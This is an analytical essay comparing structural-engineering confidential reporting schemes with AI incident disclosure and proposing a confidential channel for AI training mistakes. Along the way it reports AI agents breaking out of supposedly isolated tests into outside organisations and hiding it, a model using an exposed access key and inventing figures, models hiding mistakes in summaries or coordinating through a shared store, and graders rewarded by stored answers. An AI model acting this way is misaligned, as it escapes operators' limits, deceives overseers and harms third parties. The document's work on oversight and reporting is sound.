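Soane's argument for collecting minor events is based on the risk pyramid, which shows a few deaths at the top and many precursors below. Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance, popularised the idea in the 1930s. People disagree about whether small mishaps and disasters have the same causes, so that preventing the mishaps would also prevent the disasters, though few dispute that the mishaps are more common.

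Fires in Scottish homes show why this can be wrong. Total Flow's *Construction Product Incident Data* (2022), a consultants' report for Britain's product safety regulator, records 62,000 of them in the eleven years to 2019/20, of which 451 were fatal. Only 13 accidental fires killed more than one person, and no fire killed more than three. Studying them all would have taught someone a lot about fires started by cookers and cigarettes, but very little about how a fire could kill 72 people in Grenfell Tower. Total Flow thinks fire statistics alone would very likely not have given a clear warning of that fire.

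RAAC had the same problem. Hayes told MPs that it had two kinds of defect. The rusting, cracking and sagging that BRE had studied since the 1990s should give visible signs before a plank fails, but poor support and missing steel at the ends of planks give no such warning. Inspectors who looked for sagging could find many defective planks and still miss those most likely to fall without warning.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 300 planks sag visibly, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down a roof, and four others have too little support, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of collapses is 0.03 from sagging and 0.4 from poor support. Replacing every sagging plank would therefore cut the number of defects by 99% but the expected number of collapses by only 7%.

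Defenders of near-miss reporting can reply that events should count as precursors to a disaster only if they share a mechanism with it. By that standard, the 62,000 Scottish fires were mostly irrelevant to Grenfell, but a handful of tower fires in the Middle East involving similar cladding were highly relevant. Likewise, the classroom roof that sheared in 2017 was a better guide to Singlewell than any number of sagging planks. This argument supports reading reports closely rather than counting them, so it suits CROSS, whose panel comments on reports one at a time.

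The shared mechanism is much easier to recognise after the disaster, however. The engineer who examined the 2017 roof could have blamed the gutters, the alterations or the planks, and only the last would have suggested a danger to other schools. Total Flow adds that large disasters usually require several layers of protection to fail together. A report about a missing fire barrier may therefore describe part of what would make a fire like Grenfell possible, even if it looks nothing like Grenfell. CROSS would miss such reports if it accepted only those that resembled a known type of disaster.

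### Evidence that failures have fallen

Fatal building collapses are too rare in Britain to show whether CROSS works. Total Flow puts the 20-year chance of a collapse that kills significantly more than three people at slightly over 50%. If the chance were exactly 50% and better reporting halved the rate of such collapses, the chance of 20 years without one would rise only from 50% to 71%. Britain would have to go about 86 years without such a collapse before the chance of that happening at the original rate fell below 5%.

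Smaller failures are more common, but some go unreported, which makes them hard to count, so most of the available evidence is about whether people used the warnings. HSE's *Managing risk from reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC)* refers building owners to the RAAC alert, which the Department for Education also cites in its identification guide. *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (Simmons, 2023) updated an alert that the Ministry of Defence first issued in 2019. SCOSS has also involved large owners directly. Engineers from Highways England and Network Rail wrote its first international alert, on the Miami footbridge collapse, which was also already public.

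CROSS itself claims more. According to International Fire and Safety Journal, the scheme says that official inquiries have cited its reports and that the reports have contributed to policy and regulatory standards. Its examples are broad topics, such as RAAC, balconies and car park fires, and do not include a specific code clause that was rewritten because of a report. Soane listed a car park report among those from 2020, but a fire in Liverpool had already destroyed 1,150 cars in December 2017.

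Outside opinion of CROSS is favourable. In 2018, an ICE report on infrastructure failure recommended building on CROSS's work. IStructE calls the scheme "very effective", though IStructE helped found it and still backs it. Total Flow, which is more independent, found the reports valuable because they can expose a problem before any incident occurs, and suggested that the regulator encourage more of them. It also noted that almost all product recalls start with either a manufacturer's own monitoring or a report of concern. But these are judgements about how useful the reports seem, and none compares failures with and without the scheme.

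A researcher could test some of the earlier steps at modest cost. For example, they could have one group of engineers read report 886, then ask that group and another that had not read it to check a computer model containing the false beam from the report. If the readers caught the error no more often than the others, the report would be unlikely to prevent the same mistake in practice.

CROSS could also track what happens after each alert, as NASA's aviation scheme did with its first bulletins in 1976. SCOSS invited comments on its RAAC alert but did not ask owners to tell it what they had found, so it had no comparable figures for schools.

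## How AI developers report failures today

Developers train the most capable AI models partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, inside a simulated workspace called a training environment. A grader, which may be a short program or another AI model, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers write the tasks, build the environments and decide what earns a high score, and they can get any of this wrong.

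A training mistake is an error people make in the data, reward, grading, test environment or settings used to train an AI model. Suppose a grader runs the same ten tests on every program a model writes for a task. A program that stores the ten expected answers will pass as easily as one that performs the task. If the model finds this trick, training will reinforce it, and the average score will rise just as it would if the model were becoming a better programmer. Like the floor with half its steel, the mistake is a latent error, and it may stay hidden until a customer uses the model for something the ten tests did not cover.

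Most channels for reporting AI failures cover model misbehaviour, control incidents, security breaches or misconduct, rather than engineers' mistakes. Misbehaviour is what the model does, such as storing the answers, and it can occur even if no engineer made an identifiable mistake. A control incident occurs when an AI agent (a model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or using websites) takes significant uninstructed action that breaches the limits its operator set. In a security breach, a person or an agent gets into a computer system without permission. Misconduct means that people at the company knowingly did wrong, for instance by hiding a bad test result. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar division, covering harm that models cause but not whistleblowing or attacks by outsiders.

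A single event can fit several of these descriptions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The event was a security breach for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. The people who set up the test had also made a mistake, because the isolation did not work. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI blamed such incidents on its own insufficient security controls and on models that had advanced faster than it expected. An engineer who noticed the weak isolation before the test could have reported only the mistake, because no misbehaviour, breach or incident had happened yet.

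### How mistakes have become public

The clearest example of a faulty reward came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. In a post-mortem in early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew it.

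At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security evaluations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at a security company, says the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Engineers who build training environments could make the same mistake. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, wrote that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

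A third mistake involved an internal store of software packages at OpenAI. Models in separate training runs of a task were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they could all write to the store and used it to exchange requests and answers. This can make the grades unreliable, since a model may earn a high score with a copied answer. OpenAI published the case in September 2026 with five others.

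Developers may have to investigate before they recognise that an event began in training. Flores describes a case at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a firewall detected an agent called ROME trying to get out during training. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and identified its own agent only after comparing timestamps in the firewall logs with the records of the training run. Alibaba reported the episode as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the press did not cover it for months.

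In all these cases something visible happened first, such as flattery, a break-in or an odd message. A bad grader that makes a model slightly worse at its job would not produce such a visible sign. The public cases are therefore incomplete and skewed towards dramatic failures, just as SCOSS's sources were skewed towards collapses. TechRadar's contributor counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, but by his own tally the true number is more than 80.

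### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant wiki for German software developers with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

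OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It covers misalignment, which broadly means behaviour that the people who built or used the model did not intend. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether it needs investigation and whether to publish it. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

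Reviewers assign each case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been one of these. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

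These targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. The company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it had several cases to publish together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the first six incidents, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the earnings figures it could not find. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it 114 days later. On the 12-day track, the case would have been public by mid-June.

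Two of the six cases occurred in training. One was the message board. In the other, OpenAI found in July that models in the GPT-5.6 series had put instructions to hide mistakes in the summaries they used to continue their work. Each published report is meant to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. Those details could be very useful to another developer whose models use similar summaries. OpenAI cautions, as Soane does about CROSS, that the published cases do not show how common the problem is.

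The framework would help less with the grader that runs the same ten tests. An engineer who noticed the flaw before any model exploited it would have no misaligned behaviour to flag. If a model had already exploited it, the engineer could flag the behaviour, and the published report might name the grader as a cause. But the flag would go to people in the same company, some of whom might have approved the grader or be under pressure to release the model.

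OpenAI's staff also have a more private channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) lets them go to a manager, the personnel department, the lawyers or an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the first category of concern is potential misconduct, such as financial wrongdoing or breaking security rules. AIWI, a whistleblower group, notes that this version has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and send an update within 30 days. It also checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

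An engineer could use this policy to report a training mistake anonymously, at least if the mistake made the model unsafe. But the report would stay inside OpenAI, as United's 1974 warning stayed inside the airline.

### Sharing between companies

Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement lets them share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as tampering with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found it unclear exactly how members use the agreement.

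The agreement covers only national security and public safety, though a faulty grader could count as a safety flaw if it taught a model something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also focuses on large-scale risks, from biological and cyber misuse to loss of control. The companies also do the reporting, so what an engineer knows reaches a competitor only if her employer shares it.

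The closest thing to CROSS is still a proposal. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents less than a month earlier. The alliance was then about a week old, and it had 120 member organisations when SecurityWeek published *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

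*Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) describes a group that would collect confidential accounts of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the affected organisations and look for controls that fail repeatedly. SAFE could then publish advice, reusable tests and recommended settings. Its reviews would cover the whole system, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people who run it. A misconfigured test environment would therefore be a natural subject for SAFE, but a reward that made a model flatter its users probably would not, because it involves no security incident.

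The draft cites NASA's aviation scheme as a model, but it does not waive penalties and leaves existing legal duties in place. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID article, once reported to NASA himself after clipping restricted airspace. He notes that SAFE is instead built around participating organisations. An employee of a member company might supply the facts, but SAFE would deal mainly with the company.

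### The federal guidance and the White House task force

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had submitted visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real form and used that instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

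Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, and the police complained about the delay. TechRadar's contributor writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach affecting Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's health insurance website.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force wants to hear about a broad range of events, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety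 rules.

On 16 October three federal agencies published narrower, voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance's ten practices. The guidance defines a control incident much as above, and a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

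The word "uninstructed" excludes some events that look like control incidents. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack is not a control incident on that ground. If the agent finds a weakness that an engineer left by mistake and exploits it without being asked, that is a control incident. The guidance gives exploiting human error as an example, so it covers people's mistakes only when an agent exploits them.

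After an incident, a developer should preserve the model and its records, work out what happened and strengthen its controls before restarting. If the incident occurred in training, it should also make sure recovery does not reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. Once the developer has met any legal duty to report, it can voluntarily send accounts of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask developers to explain in these accounts why the agent acted as it did. They also want developers to share lessons with the companies that supply or test their models, and to publish information where appropriate.

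An honest account sent under this guidance could well include a training mistake. However, the lawyers who summarised the guidance advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that they can keep the results out of court. Companies that do this may be reluctant to share the results with anyone.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also intends to set up a community where organisations can continue to discuss incidents and lessons, and a separate group on containing and monitoring agents. More than 400 people attended the workshop behind these plans. An engineer might describe a mistake at such a meeting, but colleagues and competitors would know who was speaking.

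### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

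The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, that results in death or injury;
2. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
3. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage; and
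4. deception by a model against its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face breach was serious, but OpenAI reported that its agents had accessed limited private data, and there were no reports of injuries. That rules out the first two kinds, and the damage was presumably far below the third. The fourth is the most arguable, because the agents tried to hide what they had done. Officials told reporters that the incident did not meet the threshold, so they evidently did not think it met the conditions for the fourth kind either. A more cautious law might have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing this narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state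 senator behind both, called the gap a mistake.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal closely describes the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover a bad grader whose effects stayed inside the company.

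SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. It requires developers to have internal channels for such concerns. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes graders for programming tasks might not qualify, and few grading errors amount to a catastrophic risk.

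General employment law would seldom protect an employee who reported having written a bad grader. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, California protects people who disclose illegal acts, and New York also protects those who disclose a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. A bad grader is not illegal, and the employee could seldom point to a specific danger from it.

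New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office, DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports less burdensome to file. They also point out that no agreed standards exist for describing an AI incident, so reports from different companies may be hard to compare.

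In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the authorities. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observes that the German wiki fits neither category well. The whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, and they can go directly to the authorities, but here too the protection depends on a breach of the rules. The US Congress may eventually add a federal duty. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, covers serious-incident reporting, according to the software company RadarFirst.

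### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two days after OpenAI released its framework, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to close these gaps. The brief notes that the public had heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

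Kara's first two recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so a law written this way would have been much more likely to cover it. He also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

The next two recommendations would make those investigations easier by giving investigators more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action and by setting rules on what data developers must keep. Alibaba's team could trace ROME only because it had both the firewall's records and the training records. An outside victim would normally have only the firewall's records.

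Kara then suggests that governments pilot safe harbours, so that developers have a reason to report early and candidly. Finally, Kara recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, having someone check that they do it, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry. This last recommendation is the closest to what CROSS does, but under Kara's scheme the process begins with an incident or near miss, and the developer makes the report. The scheme would therefore reveal a training mistake if investigators traced an incident back to it, but not if an engineer found and corrected the mistake before it led to an incident or near miss.

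### Where an engineer could report a faulty grader

Suppose the engineer who wrote the grader discovers after the model's release that it rewarded stored answers. She has fixed it and wants engineers at other companies to check their own graders, but she does not want her name attached to the mistake. The channels available by December 2026 would handle her report as follows.

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Would it cover the grader? | Protection for her | Who could learn from it |
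|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Any employee, to senior safety staff | Only through the model's misbehaviour | Appeal if overruled | Everyone, if OpenAI publishes |
| OpenAI's concerns policy | Staff, to managers, lawyers or the Integrity Line | Yes, if it made the model unsafe | Anonymity and checks for retaliation | OpenAI |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, to each other | Only if it created a serious safety flaw | None of her own | Other members |
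| SAFE (proposed) | Organisations, to a neutral exchange | Only if it led to a security incident or near miss | Confidentiality, without immunity | Everyone, through published advice |
| Federal guidance | Developers, to NIST and the NSA | Only as the cause of a control incident or near miss | None of her own | Mainly the agencies |
| State and EU incident laws | Developers, to a public authority | Only if it caused a serious incident | Whistleblower law, if she qualifies | Mainly the authority |

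None of these channels would both take her report in confidence and pass the lesson to other developers. The Integrity Line could hide her name, but her report would stay within her own company. A report under OpenAI's framework could reach every developer, but only after her senior colleagues had reviewed the case and agreed to publish it. SAFE might eventually do both if it accepted reports from individuals and covered mistakes unrelated to security, which would require changing the August draft.

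She could also ask her employer to describe the grader in a research paper or in the technical document released with a new model. Developers have published mistakes this way, and they don't have to name the person who wrote the faulty code. But the company would decide whether and when to publish, and it might not want customers to know that a model they were already using had learned to store answers.

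## Whether a confidential scheme could work for AI training mistakes

The engineer with the faulty grader needs a channel that would both protect her and warn other developers. Someone could build one on the pattern of CROSS, but the argument for doing so depends on six premises:

1. Staff at AI developers notice training mistakes that other developers never hear of.
2. Fear of blame, liability or commercial loss is what keeps them silent.
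3. A report can hide its source, although only a few companies train the largest models.
4. Other developers can use the lessons without learning trade secrets or dangerous details.
5. Staff would trust some receiving body with their names.
6. Minor mistakes give warning of catastrophic ones.

If the first five premises are true, a scheme could spread useful lessons and improve AI products. It would guard against disasters only if the sixth is also true. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%.

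### What staff know and why they keep quiet

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light before, according to Matias and Zhang. The companies had evidently not warned one another. A reporting scheme could have helped only if somebody had noticed a problem, for example by reading the logs or learning that a test machine was connected to the internet.

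Some training mistakes are hard to recognise even afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI, because each change to the training had looked beneficial on its own. No engineer could therefore have pointed to a mistake before the release.

Other mistakes are much simpler. An engineer who reads a grader's code can find that it ignores half of a task, and will usually see at once why that matters. Staff can also report a surprise before anyone has explained it. For example, a report that several changes passed their tests separately but failed together would be useful to any developer about to combine its own changes. But it is unclear how many such discoveries would be new to other developers, because engineers at different companies read the same research and sometimes move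 between companies.

Most of the evidence that fear keeps people quiet is about companies. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded a public collection of AI harms called the AI Incident Database, blames the threat of lawsuits for companies' failure to share their own records of such harms. A detailed, honest account of what went wrong is useful evidence for a plaintiff. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Hoefer sees the same danger in the reports that federal agencies now invite, because those reports may record what engineers knew and when.

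An engineer is less likely than her company to face such a lawsuit. She may worry more about her job and her colleagues' opinion of her, or she may not want to help a competitor. If her company lost three weeks to a faulty grader, a competitor with the same fault may lose three weeks too, so staying silent gives her company a commercial advantage even when nobody fears blame. Hiding her name would not remove that advantage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim presented in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, also names competition as a possible obstacle to voluntary reporting.

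Developers have some interest in each other's safety, because a disaster at one could bring new rules and public anger on all of them. A company therefore has reason to share a mistake that might teach a model to deceive its users, but little reason to share one that only wastes computing time. So a scheme should ask for mistakes that could make a model unsafe.

Structural engineers also have competitors, and many have confidentiality clauses in their contracts. But a chartered engineer holds a personal qualification and can lose it for breaking the profession's code of conduct. Institutions that award the qualification back CROSS, so an engineer whose manager objects to a report can answer that the profession encourages reporting.

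AI staff have no such common institution. They can train models without a licence or membership of a professional body, and their duties come mainly from their employment contracts. Wei and Heim note that unions barely exist in the AI industry. Unions could otherwise have given staff some backing, as they do in aviation, where the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with them.

An engineer who described a grader to an outside body might therefore break her contract, even if that body kept her name secret. The scheme would need either a law that overrode such clauses or written permission from each company. A company giving permission would agree not to punish or sue staff for describing training mistakes to the body, and not to try to find out who had done so.

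### Hiding the source among a few developers

Outsiders must not be able to work out from a published lesson which company made the mistake, and that company must not be able to work out which employee reported it.

If six companies could have made a certain mistake, and readers have no reason to suspect any of them in particular, each has a 1 in 6 chance of being the source. If one of them recently withdrew a model with a similar fault, and readers therefore think it five times as likely as each of the others, its chance rises to 5 in 10. If 30 organisations could have made the mistake, the same suspicion would put that company's chance at only 5 in 34, or about 15%.

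The receiving body should therefore accept reports from the leading companies, smaller developers, universities, groups that release open models, and contractors who build training environments. All of them may write graders, so a lesson about graders could have come from any of them. A mistake that occurs only in the largest training runs would still have very few possible sources, so the body might have to leave it unpublished.

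Including more organisations in the scheme does not stop an engineer's own employer from identifying her, because it may recognise its mistake at once. If 14 people knew about the mistake, her manager has only 14 people to consider and may quickly think of the one who wanted to warn other companies. Staff at the receiving body can change the example and remove the date, but a lesson about a faulty rule has to describe the rule.

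Delaying publication would make the reporter harder to identify, because more people hear about a mistake over time and some leave the company. The receiving body could also hold a report until a similar one arrived and publish them together, as CROSS did with two reports on fire barriers. But developers change their methods quickly, so a lesson published a year late might be about a kind of grader that nobody uses anymore.

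CROSS can usually keep an engineer from being identified because thousands of others do similar work, but an AI scheme could not honestly promise the same. Its staff should tell each reporter how many people could be suspected of making the report, and let her withdraw it at any point before publication. Some people would still choose not to report. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems.

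### Lessons without trade secrets

CROSS explained the weak floor without naming either computer program involved. A company could likewise share most lessons about graders without revealing its data, its model design or the size of its training run. Engineers elsewhere need to know which rule was faulty and how to check for the same fault.

The cause of a training mistake can be hard to establish. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive records, such as the reasoning an agent writes out while working (its chain of thought). Developers have also been reluctant to reveal how they train their models. If a fault came from several changes acting together, as GPT-4o's flattery may have, a full explanation could reveal much of the training method.

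The receiving body could ask reporters to describe company records without handing them over. Copying files would expose a reporter to far more legal risk than writing from memory, so staff should refuse files unless the company has agreed to share them. Without the files, experts would have to qualify some conclusions, as the CROSS panel did with a house it had never seen. They could also publish a test instead of an explanation, as SAFE plans to do with security problems.

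Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures often leave developers with "no fix to deploy" (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). This is a serious problem for reports of misbehaviour, because a model may behave differently on the next attempt. A faulty grader is easier to deal with, because engineers can correct its code even if they can't predict what the model will do next.

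Some lessons could also help people who want to misuse a model. If a filter failed to remove weapons research from the training data, a detailed alert might show a malicious user what to ask for. In such cases, the receiving body should warn other developers privately and decide later whether it can publish anything. Competition law may complicate private warnings, since authorities can be suspicious of rivals that exchange technical information. Wei and Heim list this among the legal questions that policymakers should settle in advance.

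### Choosing the receiving body

| Receiving body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body without power to punish | Independent of the companies | Public-records laws may expose reports |
| Professional institution | Loyalty to a profession, not an employer | AI has no equivalent of IStructE |
| Industry group | Technical skill and access to companies | Members may hold back embarrassing lessons |
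| Company's own office | Can see the logs and correct the mistake | Lessons may never leave the company |

NASA collects confidential safety reports in aviation, independently of the regulator. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote the CircleID article, objects that the SAFE draft has no equivalent. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers report safety information to trusted people in government and industry, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported voluntary reports to the US government.

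Public bodies may find it hard to keep the information they receive confidential. Todd Hauptli, who heads the American Association of Airport Executives, told senators that airports do not get all the safety information they want. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About* reports his explanation that others fear its release under public-records laws. A public body that received reports about AI would need a clear exemption from those laws.

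NASA's confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation, has been a failure. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. An AI scheme that needed each company's permission could fail in the same way, even if everybody trusted the people running it.

Industry groups can start faster. Under the SAFE draft, members would send an initial confidential report within four business days of an incident, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback", but his company helped write the draft, and nobody had yet had to submit an embarrassing report. Accascina would let the organisation concerned correct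 errors and point out specific dangers before publication, but not decide alone whether publication was safe.

A company's own office should hear about a mistake first because it could correct a grader within hours. But like United's in-house programme, it would not warn other companies.

A professional institution would be best suited to run a confidential reporting scheme, but AI does not have one. General computing societies exist, but engineers can train models without joining them. The closest substitute is probably an independent non-profit like ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation that has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI (2026) says its experts investigate every report, reply to the sender, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. In August 2026 it began asking specifically for reports of errors by AI tools used in patient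 care.

ECRI hears from people who use AI, not from those who train it. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality or safety, 31% had seen an AI output they thought wrong or misleading in the past year and another 35% were unsure, which suggests that such errors can be hard to notice. Still, ECRI has run a confidential channel for more than fifty years without the power to punish anyone. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement if no single developer or government provided most of its funding.

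### Protecting the employee and protecting the company

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that people will not be candid without legal protection. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write less down, leaving less to learn from. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incident records into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could get a mistake corrected, but outsiders might never hear about it.

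Opponents worry that companies would use the protection to avoid responsibility. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina, thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without a report, while the public learns of an AI escape only if a company discloses it.

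Evidence from data breaches supports keeping companies liable. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

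Much of the disagreement comes from treating the employee and the company as one reporter. The employee needs assurance that her employer will not dismiss her, sue her or try to identify her. That assurance does not stop a customer from suing the company or a regulator from fining it. American pilots' immunity is also personal, but it mainly protects their licences, which AI engineers do not have. The protection should not cover deliberate sabotage.

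In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also recommend clear protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for outside evaluators, who test models without working for the developer.

A much narrower rule would be enough for the company. Courts and regulators could not obtain its report to the scheme or any correspondence about it, or use either as evidence. They could still demand the original code, logs and emails, and every legal duty to report would remain. The FAA's rule goes further and covers anything derived from a report. A company could abuse such a rule by reporting its own mistake and then claiming that investigators had found every later document because of that report.

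Even the narrow rule would need legislation. Until then, the receiving body could reduce the risk by deleting names and original accounts on a fixed schedule, but it could not safely wait for a lawsuit before it started deleting.

### Whether small mistakes warn of disasters

In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. But, as with the RAAC roofs, the minor incidents are useful warnings only if they share a mechanism with the major ones.

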